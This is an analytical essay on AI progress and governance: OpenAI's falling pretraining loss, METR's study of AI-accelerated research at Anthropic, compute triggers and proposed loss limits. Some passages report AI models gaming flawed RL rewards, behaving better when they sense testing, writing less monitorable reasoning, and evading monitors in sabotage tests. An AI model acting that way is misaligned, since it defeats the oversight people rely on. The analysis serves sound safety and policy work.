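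In the LessWrong post *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) favours **delayed research** as the explanation. gw argues that OpenAI failed to enlarge its pretraining runs for two years, then fixed the problems and applied two years of ordinary human research at once, using the computing power that had become available in the meantime for several larger runs. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming together. gw estimates that five or six months separated Spud from GPT-6.2, long enough for a very large training run of three to four months.

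gw does not claim that this is certainly true, but calls it the "null hypothesis to beat" and criticised METR for leaving it out. That is a fair criticism. The explanation relies on events that people already knew about, and it accounts for the flat years as well as the sudden fall.

The timing of the fall in loss is a problem for the simplest version of gw's explanation. Spud, the model that was supposed to contain the backlog, was probably GPT-5.5, since the news site tokenfeed reports that Brockman also presented GPT-5.5 as the result of a two-year effort. GPT-5.5's loss was close to that of GPT-4.5, released a year earlier, so most of the fall came after GPT-5.5. gw can reply that GPT-4.5 was exceptionally large. If GPT-5.5 matched it with much less compute, OpenAI already had the better methods and only had to use them in bigger runs. Comparing the two models' training FLOP would show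 whether this is right.

Anthropic's pretraining losses are the best available evidence for choosing between the last two explanations. Its researchers also use AI agents heavily, so if agents caused most of OpenAI's acceleration, Anthropic should show a similar one. Anthropic's acceleration is less clear, and according to Techkoll, METR suggests this is partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026 while Anthropic's kept falling.

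OpenAI's loss fell by 19% from GPT-4o to its unreleased model, and Anthropic's also fell by 19% from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to its best internal model in November. The test data differ, so equal percentages don't prove equal progress. But they are what one would expect if both companies made about the same progress overall and OpenAI made most of its progress late.

gw's explanation is therefore the most convincing account of why the bend at OpenAI is so sharp. It leaves room for AI assistance to have sped up the last few steps, and possibly Anthropic's progress too. The losses of 2027 should help. If OpenAI has used up its backlog and loss keeps falling at 0.156 a year or faster without a matching rise in compute, AI assistance becomes much more likely.

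### No matching jump in the capability indexes

Loss fell much faster in 2026, but the measured capabilities of OpenAI's models did not show a similar speedup. In a December 5 research note, METR's Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich compared the losses with two indexes, Epoch AI's ECI and METR's Capability Index (MCI). According to Techkoll, neither index shows a break at the corresponding time.

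The three researchers suggest that a model's results depend on both its pretraining and how well it uses additional output tokens, for example to reason at length. OpenAI's models have differed over time in the balance between the two. Models can use output tokens flexibly on both indexes, so scores can rise through better reasoning while loss hardly changes. They offer this as a possible explanation in an unfinished note, not as METR's settled view.

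The idea fits the earlier history. As nostalgebraist observes, OpenAI's capability trend has been roughly straight since it accelerated in 2024. If the idea is right, most of the gains came from reasoning until late 2025, and a growing share came from pretraining afterwards, while the overall pace stayed the same.

An index can also fail to reflect an important change, because an average across many benchmarks gives little weight to a rare ability such as solving a famous open problem. OpenAI's model at a loss of about 0.76 produced groundbreaking mathematics, which matters for predicting what AI can do in research. The steady indexes are good evidence against a sevenfold acceleration in general capability, but weaker evidence that nothing important changed.

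### What a compute trigger would have registered

For a trigger based on effective compute, the change in pace is easier to estimate than the compute itself. If E is 0.4 and α is 0.15, a fall in loss of 0.09 from a starting value of 0.88 corresponds to a fourfold increase in effective compute. That fall takes about four years at METR's earlier rate and seven months at the later one. Other values of E and α change both intervals, but the first is always 7.1 times as long as the second, because loss must fall by the same amount at either rate to reach the trigger.

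A company that measured effective compute by loss would therefore have tested its models rarely in 2024 and 2025, when reasoning brought large gains. In 2026 it would have tested them about seven times as often, although the capability indexes show no matching acceleration. The extra tests might still have been useful, because later reinforcement learning can achieve more with a better base model.

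How a trigger based on raw compute would have behaved depends on the missing FLOP figures. Suppose effective compute grew 6.4-fold between GPT-5.5 and the model at 0.76:

| Source of the 6.4-fold growth | Growth in raw compute | Twofold raw trigger | Fourfold raw trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger runs alone | 6.4-fold | fires | fires |
| Larger runs and better methods equally | 2.5-fold | fires | does not fire |
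| Better methods alone | none | does not fire | does not fire |

All three rows would produce the same point on OpenAI's graph. Compute triggers worked as intended if the first row is right, but if the last is right, OpenAI made its largest pretraining advance in years without setting one off. The graph also doesn't show whether any of the models crossed the fixed US threshold of 10^26 FLOP, or by how much.

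Raschka asked for the same plot with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. OpenAI has a commercial reason to refuse, because showing loss against compute would reveal to competitors how efficient its methods are. Pachocki wrote that publishing the losses alone already "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand". OpenAI could instead share the FLOP figures confidentially with an outside evaluator, who could publish only whether each model would have crossed a twofold, fourfold or sixfold trigger relative to the previous model.

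## AI doing AI research, and how fast thresholds then go out of date

OpenAI's loss record doesn't show how much AI systems contributed to the faster progress of 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have each given more direct evidence by describing how much research work their AI agents do, and an outside group has examined whether Anthropic's models improve faster as a result. If AI speeds up research, most of the gain should come from better algorithmic efficiency, because agents can improve training code much sooner than anyone can build more chips.

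### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

A small METR team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time employees, worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. The team interviewed around fifteen people and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the findings, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens for the analysis.

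METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's capabilities index, which has risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the scores gave speedups from 1.1 to 2.9 times. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4, possibly because Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than other companies do.

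In the blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos, with no other change of pace. He thinks adding Anthropic's unreleased internal models rules out that reading. Their inclusion raised the estimate from about 1.7 in an earlier system card to 1.9. He also notes that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

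*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain Anthropic's current acceleration. A trigger based on raw compute would therefore have fired no more often than before. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. Taken literally, this means Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help, instead of 1.9 times. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself, though researchers had seen "signs of life".

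Readers cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The redacted material includes METR's estimates of algorithmic progress, which an outsider would need to work out Anthropic's effective compute. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of this too.

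The process also raises some doubts. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety, and Bot Mutiny adds that METR had not yet reached a conclusion on it. One member of the METR team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague reviewed that person's work. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, note that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when it invited METR in, and that until now most information of this kind has come from the companies themselves. A redacted outside study is still better evidence than a company's own account.

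Anthropic said in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, which requires progress at twice the fastest earlier pace. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the study and did not see the unredacted version. The public estimates are below the required factor of two. The central estimate is 1.9, and the one that includes all developers is 1.4. In a companion study, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models of July 15 were low, but thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

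### A late gain from reinforcement learning?

nostalgebraist's account of the period suggests another cause. If Anthropic adopted large-scale RL for reasoning later than OpenAI did, its models may simply have made the same leap a year or more later, with or without AI researchers.

The numbers fit this explanation well. METR's factor of 1.9 is a 90% increase, which matches the increase Epoch AI found for the field's best models from April 2024, around when companies turned to reasoning models and RL. METR's baseline period starts in March 2024, so on nostalgebraist's account Anthropic was behind for most of it, which would make normal progress look too slow. METR lists an unusually slow historical rate among the ways it could be wrong. The explanation also fits the lower figure for all developers, because the rest of the field had already sped up by then.

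Anthropic's fast trend has lasted a year, but this is weak evidence that it is more than a late adopter's temporary gain, because the industry's faster pace lasted two years. METR gives a better answer, accepting that other factors probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025 but attributing the continued pace mainly to AI. Its reasons are in the redacted evidence, which included separate figures for pretraining and RL. RL is therefore a good explanation of how the acceleration began. METR's judgement about what sustains it deserves some weight, because METR saw data that its critics have not, but outsiders cannot confirm it.

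The cause of the speed-up matters for Anthropic's threshold, which requires that automation plausibly explain much of it. A trigger based on raw compute does not measure the extra progress, whether it comes from RL or from AI agents, so the cause matters less there.

### What agents do at OpenAI and Google

In September, OpenAI reported that its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, where an agent-workday is eight hours of an agent's running time. Before June, agents had run for fewer hours in total than people worked. OpenAI also reported that researchers were running more experiments each than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, though the company's computing power had also grown a lot.

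In its November update, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, OpenAI estimates that in October agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that they did best at monitoring training runs, with 79% success, and failed at 75% of the tasks that involved writing complex code to run models. The median researcher now used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, about four times as much as in August, and the heaviest users up to $23,000.

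These success rates cover only the tasks that researchers chose to hand over. Researchers may hold back work they expect agents to get wrong, which inflates the rates, or assign harder tasks as agents improve, which hides progress. People still do most of the planning, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of what agents wrote in August. People also had to step in at least once in over half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks.

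In October 2026, Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the company's internal capability index had risen steadily. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment. If so, a compute threshold would have worked at Google as its designers intended.

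Six weeks later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*. Both statements can be true, because AI may do much of the work behind each improvement while the overall pace stays the same, for example if easier sources of progress have run out. Anthropic rewrote its threshold in July to exclude this case.

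### More code and better experiments

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that Claude wrote more than 80% of the new code. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity and not quality. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI, which Anthropic also considered somewhat too high.

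The effect of eight times as much code on research depends on how much of research is coding. Kwa (2026), of METR, argues that under standard economic assumptions, the increase implies that researchers have become more than twice as productive, provided the code is as good as before. Others at METR disagree. In a simple formula, coding has weight s in research and other work has weight 1 − s, so eight times as much code multiplies research output by 8^s. Output rises 2.8-fold if coding counts for half of research and 1.5-fold if it counts for a fifth.

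Some sceptics have also questioned the survey. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets the claim as meaning that AI benefits Anthropic as much as if its staff did everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. The post calls this very unlikely, but it appeared before METR's study, which makes a large effect easier to believe.

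Anthropic has a more controlled test of one research skill. It asks each new Claude model to make the code for training a small AI model run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about a 52-fold speed-up in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. The results show how good models have become at a task with a fixed goal and a quick, reliable score. They don't imply a 52-fold speed-up of Anthropic's large training runs, because engineers have already heavily optimised the code for those runs.

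Models have improved more slowly at choosing what to work on. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had made a poor choice about what to do next, and asked models what they would have done instead. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged the answers. Opus 4.5 beat the human choice 51% of the time and Mythos Preview 64%. But Anthropic picked only cases where the human choice had been poor, so the test doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than researchers in general.

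Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking the share of research that AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolates the first measure and expects Claude to be leading Anthropic's research by mid-2027. Figures on compute allocation would cover the research experiments that the legal thresholds mostly leave out. Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators verify such figures, but the plan is less convincing because the company cancelled METR's check of its compute.

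### Agents against human record-holders

The NanoGPT speedrun provides public evidence about AI research that no company can redact. Volunteers compete to train a small language model to a set level of performance in the shortest time. In July 2026, METR used the contest to compare what AI agents and people achieve per dollar.

METR first estimated that a 1% improvement by human contributors costs about $2,500. Two frequent contributors said it took about 16 hours, or $2,400 at $150 an hour, and an AI judge that read past contributions gave a similar figure. METR then had agents try to improve on the March 2026 record, a training time of 85.56 seconds, and spent more than $10,000 in total. For each model, it looked for the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which human work starts to give a better return than the agent.

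The horizons ranged from $0 to $3,000. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements, about 70% of which met the contest's standard for acceptance. All the agents did best with small budgets, then ran out of the kinds of ideas they could find.

At METR's price of about $2,500 of human work per 1% gain, a fourfold gain takes roughly 140 steps of 1%, or $350,000. The first $3,000 buys only about 1.2%, so an agent that beats people up to that point covers less than a hundredth of the way from one fourfold trigger to the next. METR concluded that agents working alone had no dramatic effect on progress in the contest.

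This result is hard to reconcile with a doubling of progress at Anthropic, but the two studies measured different things. METR's agents had no human partners, and the best of them were older than the models Anthropic was using internally by October. Volunteers had also been improving the NanoGPT code for years, which left few easy gains. The contest is good evidence against fully automated research in mid-2026, but it provides little evidence about researchers who direct several agents at once.

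### From faster researchers to faster progress

Better AI makes AI research easier, which leads to better AI. The strength of this feedback loop depends on how much each cycle improves AI, and two things reduce that improvement.

The first is that researchers need chips to test their ideas. Cotra uses a simple model in which labour and experiment compute are equally important:

research output = √(labour × experiment compute)

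If a company's chips stay the same, four times the labour only doubles its output. In Anthropic's ninefold example, doubling overall progress requires improving efficiency three times as fast, which takes 3² = 9 times the labour. Cotra gives a range of four- to ninefold to allow for uncertainty.

The second is that ideas get harder to find. When progress speeds up, researchers use up the easy improvements sooner, so they need ever more labour to keep up the new pace. Cotra therefore estimates that AI now makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as fast. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about twelve times.

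Cotra's result depends on the weights given to labour and compute, so the model's agreement with the staff is weaker evidence than it seems. Tripling output takes 27 times the labour if labour counts for a third of research and compute for two-thirds, but only about five times if those weights are reversed. METR's NanoGPT agents spent 70–90% of most budgets on experiments, although METR thought its set-up wasted chips. OpenAI also calls compute a "gating factor" that may become more important as other bottlenecks ease.

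### Can the loop keep accelerating?

Davidson describes a number that many models of this question have in common:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

If inputs double and efficiency quadruples over the same period, r is 2. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, each doubling of efficiency lets the company run twice as many AI researchers. When r is above 1, twice the labour more than doubles efficiency again, so progress keeps speeding up; when r is below 1, each round adds less than the one before, so progress slows down. In Davidson's illustration, the curves with r above 1 rise steeply within five to eight months, and those with r below 1 flatten.

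This calculation treats labour as the only input. If experiments matter as much as labour and the company gets no new chips, doubling the labour raises total input by a factor of only √2, or about 1.41. r then has to be 2 for efficiency to double. More efficient training would also reduce the compute some experiments need, so the required r is probably between 1 and 2.

Scale-dependent improvements, which help more in larger training runs, make r harder to estimate. If researchers discover a method when runs are small but measure its benefit years later when runs are large, they credit research with a gain that came partly from extra chips. That part of the gain would be missing in an intelligence explosion, where AI improves itself faster than anyone can build chips, so past data would make r look too high.

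Davidson accepts this argument but expects the effect to be small, because companies probably compare their methods every few months, and training runs don't grow much in that time. The estimate by Gundlach and colleagues covers a decade, and two scale-dependent inventions supplied most of the gain, so it exaggerates r far more than a comparison with last year's methods would.

Even a small correction to r can change whether a company expects progress to accelerate or slow. In Davidson's example, the gain is 3.3-fold when the company measures it on the larger new run and 2.5-fold when it holds compute constant. The second gain is about 24% smaller on a logarithmic scale, so r also falls by 24%. A company that had estimated r at 1.5 would correct it to 1.1 and still expect acceleration, but one that had estimated 1.2 would correct it to 0.9 and expect a slowdown. Davidson's numbers are made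 up, so he asks companies to publish real ones, but Anthropic redacted the closest equivalent that METR saw.

### Triggers at twice the normal pace

A compute trigger can fail long before any intelligence explosion, as Anthropic's example of doubled progress shows. Raw compute grows threefold in a year and efficiency 27-fold, so effective compute grows 81-fold. The intervals below come from the formula t = ln k / ln g, where t is the number of years needed to grow k-fold at a rate of g-fold per year.

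| | Normal progress | Doubled progress |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in raw compute | 3-fold | 3-fold |
| Yearly growth in efficiency | 3-fold | 27-fold |
| Yearly growth in effective compute | 9-fold | 81-fold |
| Fourfold trigger on effective compute fires every | 7.6 months | 3.8 months |
| Fourfold trigger on raw compute fires every | 15 months | 15 months |
| Growth in effective compute between two raw triggers | 16-fold | 256-fold |
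| Time for a model that needs 10^26 FLOP to need only 10^25 | 25 months | 8 months |

The trigger on effective compute fires twice as often when progress is twice as fast, while the raw trigger fires no more often than before. From one crossing of the raw trigger to the next, effective compute grows 256-fold, which is four fourfold steps (4^4 = 256), and the rule doesn't require the company to test after the first three.

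METR's measured pace is close to this example. If each point on the index always takes the same multiple of effective compute, a pace 1.9 times the normal ninefold a year increases effective compute by 9^1.9, or about 65-fold, a year, and a fourfold trigger fires every 4.0 months. The trigger fires every 5.4 months at METR's lower figure of 1.4, and every 2.7 months at 2.8, the top of its interval. Even at 1.4, a company that schedules its tests by the old rate would run them about two months late.

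The time limits in Anthropic's policies work less well. Effective compute would grow ninefold in the six months that version 3.4 allows between Risk Reports, but only threefold in the three months that Anthropic set as the limit in 2023.

Fixed legal thresholds would go out of date faster than lawmakers plan to review them. New York's new office publishes its first report in January 2028. If efficiency grew 27-fold a year from December 2026 until then, the compute needed for a given capability would have fallen 36-fold. A model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would then take about 3 × 10^24, which is below even the European threshold.

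Scale-dependent improvements would slow that decline, since their full gain appears only in the largest runs. Suppose that after a year the new methods are 27 times as efficient in runs of 10^26 FLOP, but the gain halves with each tenfold reduction in size. A developer who only wants to match last year's 10^26 FLOP model can train a smaller one, but the gain at that size is about 12.6-fold. The smaller model then needs 8 × 10^24 FLOP, instead of the 4 × 10^24 it would need with the full gain. Both figures are below the European threshold of 10^25, so scale dependence would give regulators a few extra months at most.

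### A million-fold year

Progress could go well beyond a doubling if AI took over research completely. In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, Ryan Greenblatt gives a median estimate of six orders of magnitude, or a million-fold gain in effective compute from better software, in the first year after full automation. He defines full automation as the point where removing all but five or ten of the people working on AI research would slow progress by less than 5%. He also reaches a similar figure by counting five years of normal progress at about 15-fold a year, which comes to roughly 760,000-fold. The estimate assumes the company goes as fast as it can, and Greenblatt calls the post more speculative than most of his work.

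A company on this path, with millionfold growth in a year, would cross a fourfold trigger about ten times, or once every five weeks, because 4^10 is slightly more than a million. It would cross OpenAI's old twofold trigger about every two and a half weeks and Google DeepMind's sixfold trigger about every seven.

Even at a fast pace, each crossing would still mark a meaningful change in capability if Greenblatt's guess is about right. He guesses that a tenfold increase in effective compute moves a model up by about 1.2 standard deviations among the members of a profession, and also allows three times as many copies to run at 1.25 times the speed. His evidence is thin and includes the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on exams such as the LSAT. A fourfold increase would then move a model up by about 0.7 standard deviations, enough to lift a median exam candidate to the 76th percentile.

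Effective compute rises in jumps, from one model to the next. If a new model takes three months to develop, it would have about 32 times the effective compute of the last one at Greenblatt's pace, compared with three times at the 81-fold pace. At Greenblatt's pace, every new model would pass two fourfold steps at once. The trigger would then amount to a rule that a company must test every model, which the company could adopt without measuring effective compute.

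A fixed threshold would stop making sense after a million-fold gain in efficiency. Training that now takes 10^26 FLOP would then take 10^20, which one A100 chip could perform in four days at its rated speed. This is not a forecast, because a gain at the frontier may not hold in a run a million times smaller. But with gains on this scale, a legislature could not keep a compute threshold useful by lowering it once a year.

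### Tests take weeks or months

In version 2.0 of its policy, Anthropic aimed to finish comprehensive tests and decide on safeguards within about a month. Outside reviews take longer. METR published its review of Anthropic's July 15 models on November 5, 16 weeks later. The table shows how much effective compute would grow in each of these periods.

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Fourfold trigger fires every | Growth during a month of tests | Growth during a 16-week review |
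|---|---|---|---|
| 9-fold (normal progress) | 7.6 months | 1.2-fold | 2.0-fold |
| 65-fold (METR's estimate for Anthropic) | 4.0 months | 1.4-fold | 3.6-fold |
| 81-fold (doubled progress) | 3.8 months | 1.4-fold | 3.9-fold |
| Million-fold (Greenblatt's estimate) | 5 weeks | 3.2-fold | 72-fold |

A month of testing is manageable at twice the normal pace, but at Greenblatt's pace it would end about a week before the next threshold crossing, leaving little time to put new safeguards in place. An outside review like METR's already takes almost as long as it can, because effective compute nearly quadruples while the evaluators work. By the time the review of the July models came out, Anthropic could have had models that needed a new review.

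Companies can shorten some of this work by having AI run the tests, as OpenAI does with its automated evaluations. But human experts still have to check that the tests measure the right things, which isn't getting easier. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that abilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure. Laboratory trials with human volunteers, which Anthropic used to study biological risks, can go only as fast as people can work.

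A company can also wait to train anything larger until the tests are finished. This stops growth in training compute, but research into better methods can continue. When OpenAI restricted its Astra model in August 2026, the computing power that its RL teams gave to Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week. They gave 17% more to other models, which offset about 85% of the reduction. If efficiency kept growing 27-fold a year during a two-month pause, it would rise 1.7-fold, and the next training run would begin almost halfway to another fourfold trigger with no increase in training compute.

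## Proposals to limit loss or measured capability instead of compute

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic began to discuss limits that do not depend on the size of a training run. OpenAI's chief scientist proposed limits on pretraining loss, and Anthropic's chief science officer replied with a combination of several measures. Two outside researchers worked on a limit for the compute that companies use for research.

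These proposals go further than the triggers in the early safety frameworks because a limit stops a company from building stronger models until the company meets a condition.

### Pachocki's common limits

On November 22, 2026, Pachocki argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity, another way of expressing pretraining loss, and base shared safety standards on it. According to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026), developers would promise not to cross common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they understood what their models were doing and had better tools for monitoring them. One would be a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. Developers would also agree on how to test models and check each other's safety claims.

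According to 机器之心, Pachocki chose loss because it summarises a wide range of abilities in one number and does not reach a ceiling as benchmarks do. His other reasons were that loss can give early warning of abilities nobody has tested for yet, and that developers can measure it before RL, the stage in which a model may first behave dangerously.

Pachocki did not propose a level or a start date for the first limit. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at losses between 0.68 and 0.70, and its best model in November was at 0.732. At the rate of 0.156 a year that Cotra, Denain and Cunningham measured for 2026, OpenAI would go from 0.732 to 0.70 in about two and a half months and to 0.68 in about four. The companies would therefore have to agree on a limit quickly for it to apply before those abilities appear.

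They would also have to define the milestone that allows them to cross it. Suppose outside testers hide 300 sabotage attempts in an AI agent's ordinary work, and the company's monitor catches all of them. The monitor's true miss rate could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. To show that it misses fewer than one attempt in a thousand, the testers would need about 3,000 attempts without a miss, and the attempts would have to resemble those a real model would make.

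### Why loss registers better methods

Suppose a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP and reaches a loss of 0.80. It then finds methods that are three times as efficient and trains another model with the same compute. With E at 0.4 and α at 0.15, the scaling law gives the new loss as

0.4 + 0.4 × 3^(−0.15) ≈ 0.74

A limit at 0.75 would stop the second model, but a limit on raw compute would treat the two models as equal. Conversely, Magic's first model and DeepSeek V4 Pro had the same loss on private code, so a loss limit would treat them alike, although one used about 50 times as much compute as the other.

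A limit on effective compute would also count these gains, but the company would first have to convert the fall in loss into a multiple of compute, and the result depends heavily on E and α. A limit set directly on loss avoids this conversion.

Kaplan agrees that loss is now a much better guide to capability than total training compute, because better algorithms have driven most of the recent gains. 机器之心 reports that he thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP in one training run, even with no restriction on the pace of its research. Compute would still matter, but much of it would go to experiments, synthetic data and RL.

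Since June 2026, Anthropic has called for lowering the legal threshold for large developers to 10^25 FLOP. If efficiency improves 27-fold a year, as in the example of doubled progress, the lower threshold would offset only about eight months of these gains. The training compute for Magic's second base model was already well below 10^25 FLOP.

In a comment quoted by thezvi, METR's Ajeya Cotra welcomed OpenAI's publication and called perplexity "a natural metric to track and create limits around". Another METR employee, speaking personally, was unsure that perplexity was exactly the right metric but thought it was much better than compute alone.

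### One limit, two scales

OpenAI and Anthropic measure loss on different text and divide it into tokens differently. Faisal reports that Kaplan therefore compares only the shapes of their curves, not their heights. Under a common limit of 0.70, OpenAI would not yet have reached the limit on its own scale, but Anthropic's first Claude model, from March 2023, would already have passed it, with a loss of 0.313 on Anthropic's scale.

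Developers could solve the tokenizer problem by reporting bits per byte, as Magic did. They would also all need to use the same test text. If the text were published, it could end up in training data, so an outside evaluator would have to keep it secret and run the measurements.

Choosing the text used to measure loss would be harder, because a test made mostly of code would favour companies that specialise in other subjects. Their models would have a higher loss on the test than their general ability suggests, so the companies could develop them further before reaching the limit. An average over many subjects would be fairer, but it could hide rapid progress in one of them. Average loss also depends mainly on the most common strings of text, while the abilities that matter for safety may depend on rare ones.

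Another option is for each company to set limits relative to its own best model. thezvi accepts that the numbers may not be comparable across companies at first, because the main interest is how loss changes within one family of models. A limit 5% below the current best loss would be about 0.695 for OpenAI and 0.214 for Anthropic. This avoids the need for a common scale, but as with any relative trigger, a company that is far behind would have to stop after the same percentage improvement as the leader, even though its models are less dangerous.

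### How a developer could make loss look worse

Kaplan replied on December 4. He shares the aim of preventing AI systems from improving themselves without human oversight. He considers loss an excellent research tool but thinks it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

The most obvious problem with limiting loss is that loss does not include the effects of reinforcement learning. A loss limit of 0.89 on OpenAI's scale would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher on Anthropic's capabilities index.

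Kaplan's next objection is that developers could easily raise the loss they report without making the finished model any weaker. 机器之心 lists several ways:

- **Changing the learning rate.** This is the size of each adjustment to the model's parameters. Developers normally reduce it towards the end of pretraining, which lowers the loss. A company near the limit could reduce it less and make up the difference later.
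- **Changing the training goal.** A company could add other goals to next-token prediction, or use text diffusion, in which a model learns to restore corrupted text.
- **Using unfamiliar test text.** A model has a higher loss on text whose format differs from its training data.

These changes would cost the company very little, because customers pay for the finished model and do not care about its pretraining loss. A company could lower its score on a capabilities index only by selling a worse product or hiding what the model can do, which auditors could detect more easily.

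Even a small increase in measured loss would benefit OpenAI. At the 2026 rate, an increase of 0.02 would give the company almost seven more weeks before it reached a limit.

An outside evaluator could prevent some of this by taking a copy of the model and finishing its training with a standard learning-rate schedule before measuring the loss. The evaluator would need access to the model's weights and some compute. This method would not solve the problem for diffusion models, which do not predict text one token at a time.

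Pretraining also no longer has a clear end point. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) describes a middle stage in which developers train the model on high-quality text and examples of reasoning to prepare it for RL. Lambert considers it unclear whether a true base model, with little ability to reason in writing, still exists even inside the companies. A rule limiting loss would therefore have to specify when to measure it, or developers could choose the most convenient moment.

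### Would a loss limit make AI riskier?

Kaplan's third objection is that a limit applied only to pretraining would give companies an incentive to train smaller base models and use much more RL to improve them. They could also move some next-token prediction into the RL stage, where it would not count as pretraining.

Developers are already shifting compute to RL. Lambert estimates that RL now uses more compute than pretraining on balance. Reflection pretrained its model Beam on 6,144 chips for just under four weeks, then ran RL on about 10,500 chips of the same type for four weeks, so RL used at least 1.7 times as much chip time as pretraining.

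Kaplan thinks heavy RL on a weak base model may be more dangerous than pretraining a stronger one. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of RL environments, which are sets of tasks with automatic rewards. If the reward in one is flawed, the model can learn to pursue a high score by unwanted means. According to 机器之心, some recent alignment incidents were linked to faulty environments.

Anthropic also published scores from automated alignment audits of four models that had gone through post-training together. A lower score means less misaligned behaviour. Haiku 5.5, which had the weakest base model, scored 3.19, followed by Sonnet 5.5 with 3.10, Opus 5.5 with 2.79 and Fable 5.2 with 2.67.

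Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 showed the most awareness that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better during the audit than it otherwise would. The comparison also varied the base model, not the amount of RL. It suggests that stronger base models respond better to similar training, but it does not show that adding RL to a weak base model makes that model less safe. Anthropic could test this by training copies of the same base model with different amounts of RL and auditing each one.

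Some evidence points the other way. OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without written reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. It also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning had become somewhat less readable. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning on request. Kaplan acknowledges these problems but expects the models used as monitors to improve along with the models they watch.

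His argument is a good reason to limit RL as well, but it does not show that pretraining should be unlimited. Pachocki's proposal already allows for "other measurements", so the two positions are closer than they appear in the public dispute.

### Several measures and outside evaluators

Kaplan proposes keeping loss as an early warning and tracking several other measures alongside it, according to 机器之心:

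- scores on a capabilities index after post-training
- tests of whether a model can evade monitoring
- how much AI speeds up AI research, and how much of that research people still take part in

He also wants independent evaluators to work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to this. The evaluators would test unreleased models, which are most likely to speed up research. This access matters because a limit of 180 on Anthropic's index would not yet affect any released Claude model (Fable 5.2 scores 179.4), but Anthropic has had an internal model above that level since September.

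Kaplan's combination would catch gains from RL that a loss limit misses, and a developer would find it harder to manipulate every measure at once. But he does not give levels for the measures or a rule for combining them, and that rule would make a large difference. Suppose there are four measures, each of which detects 80% of meaningful changes and gives a false alarm in 10% of other cases. If their errors are independent, the results are:

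| Rule | Meaningful changes detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Any one measure is enough | 99.8% | 34% |
| All four must agree | 41% | 0.01% |

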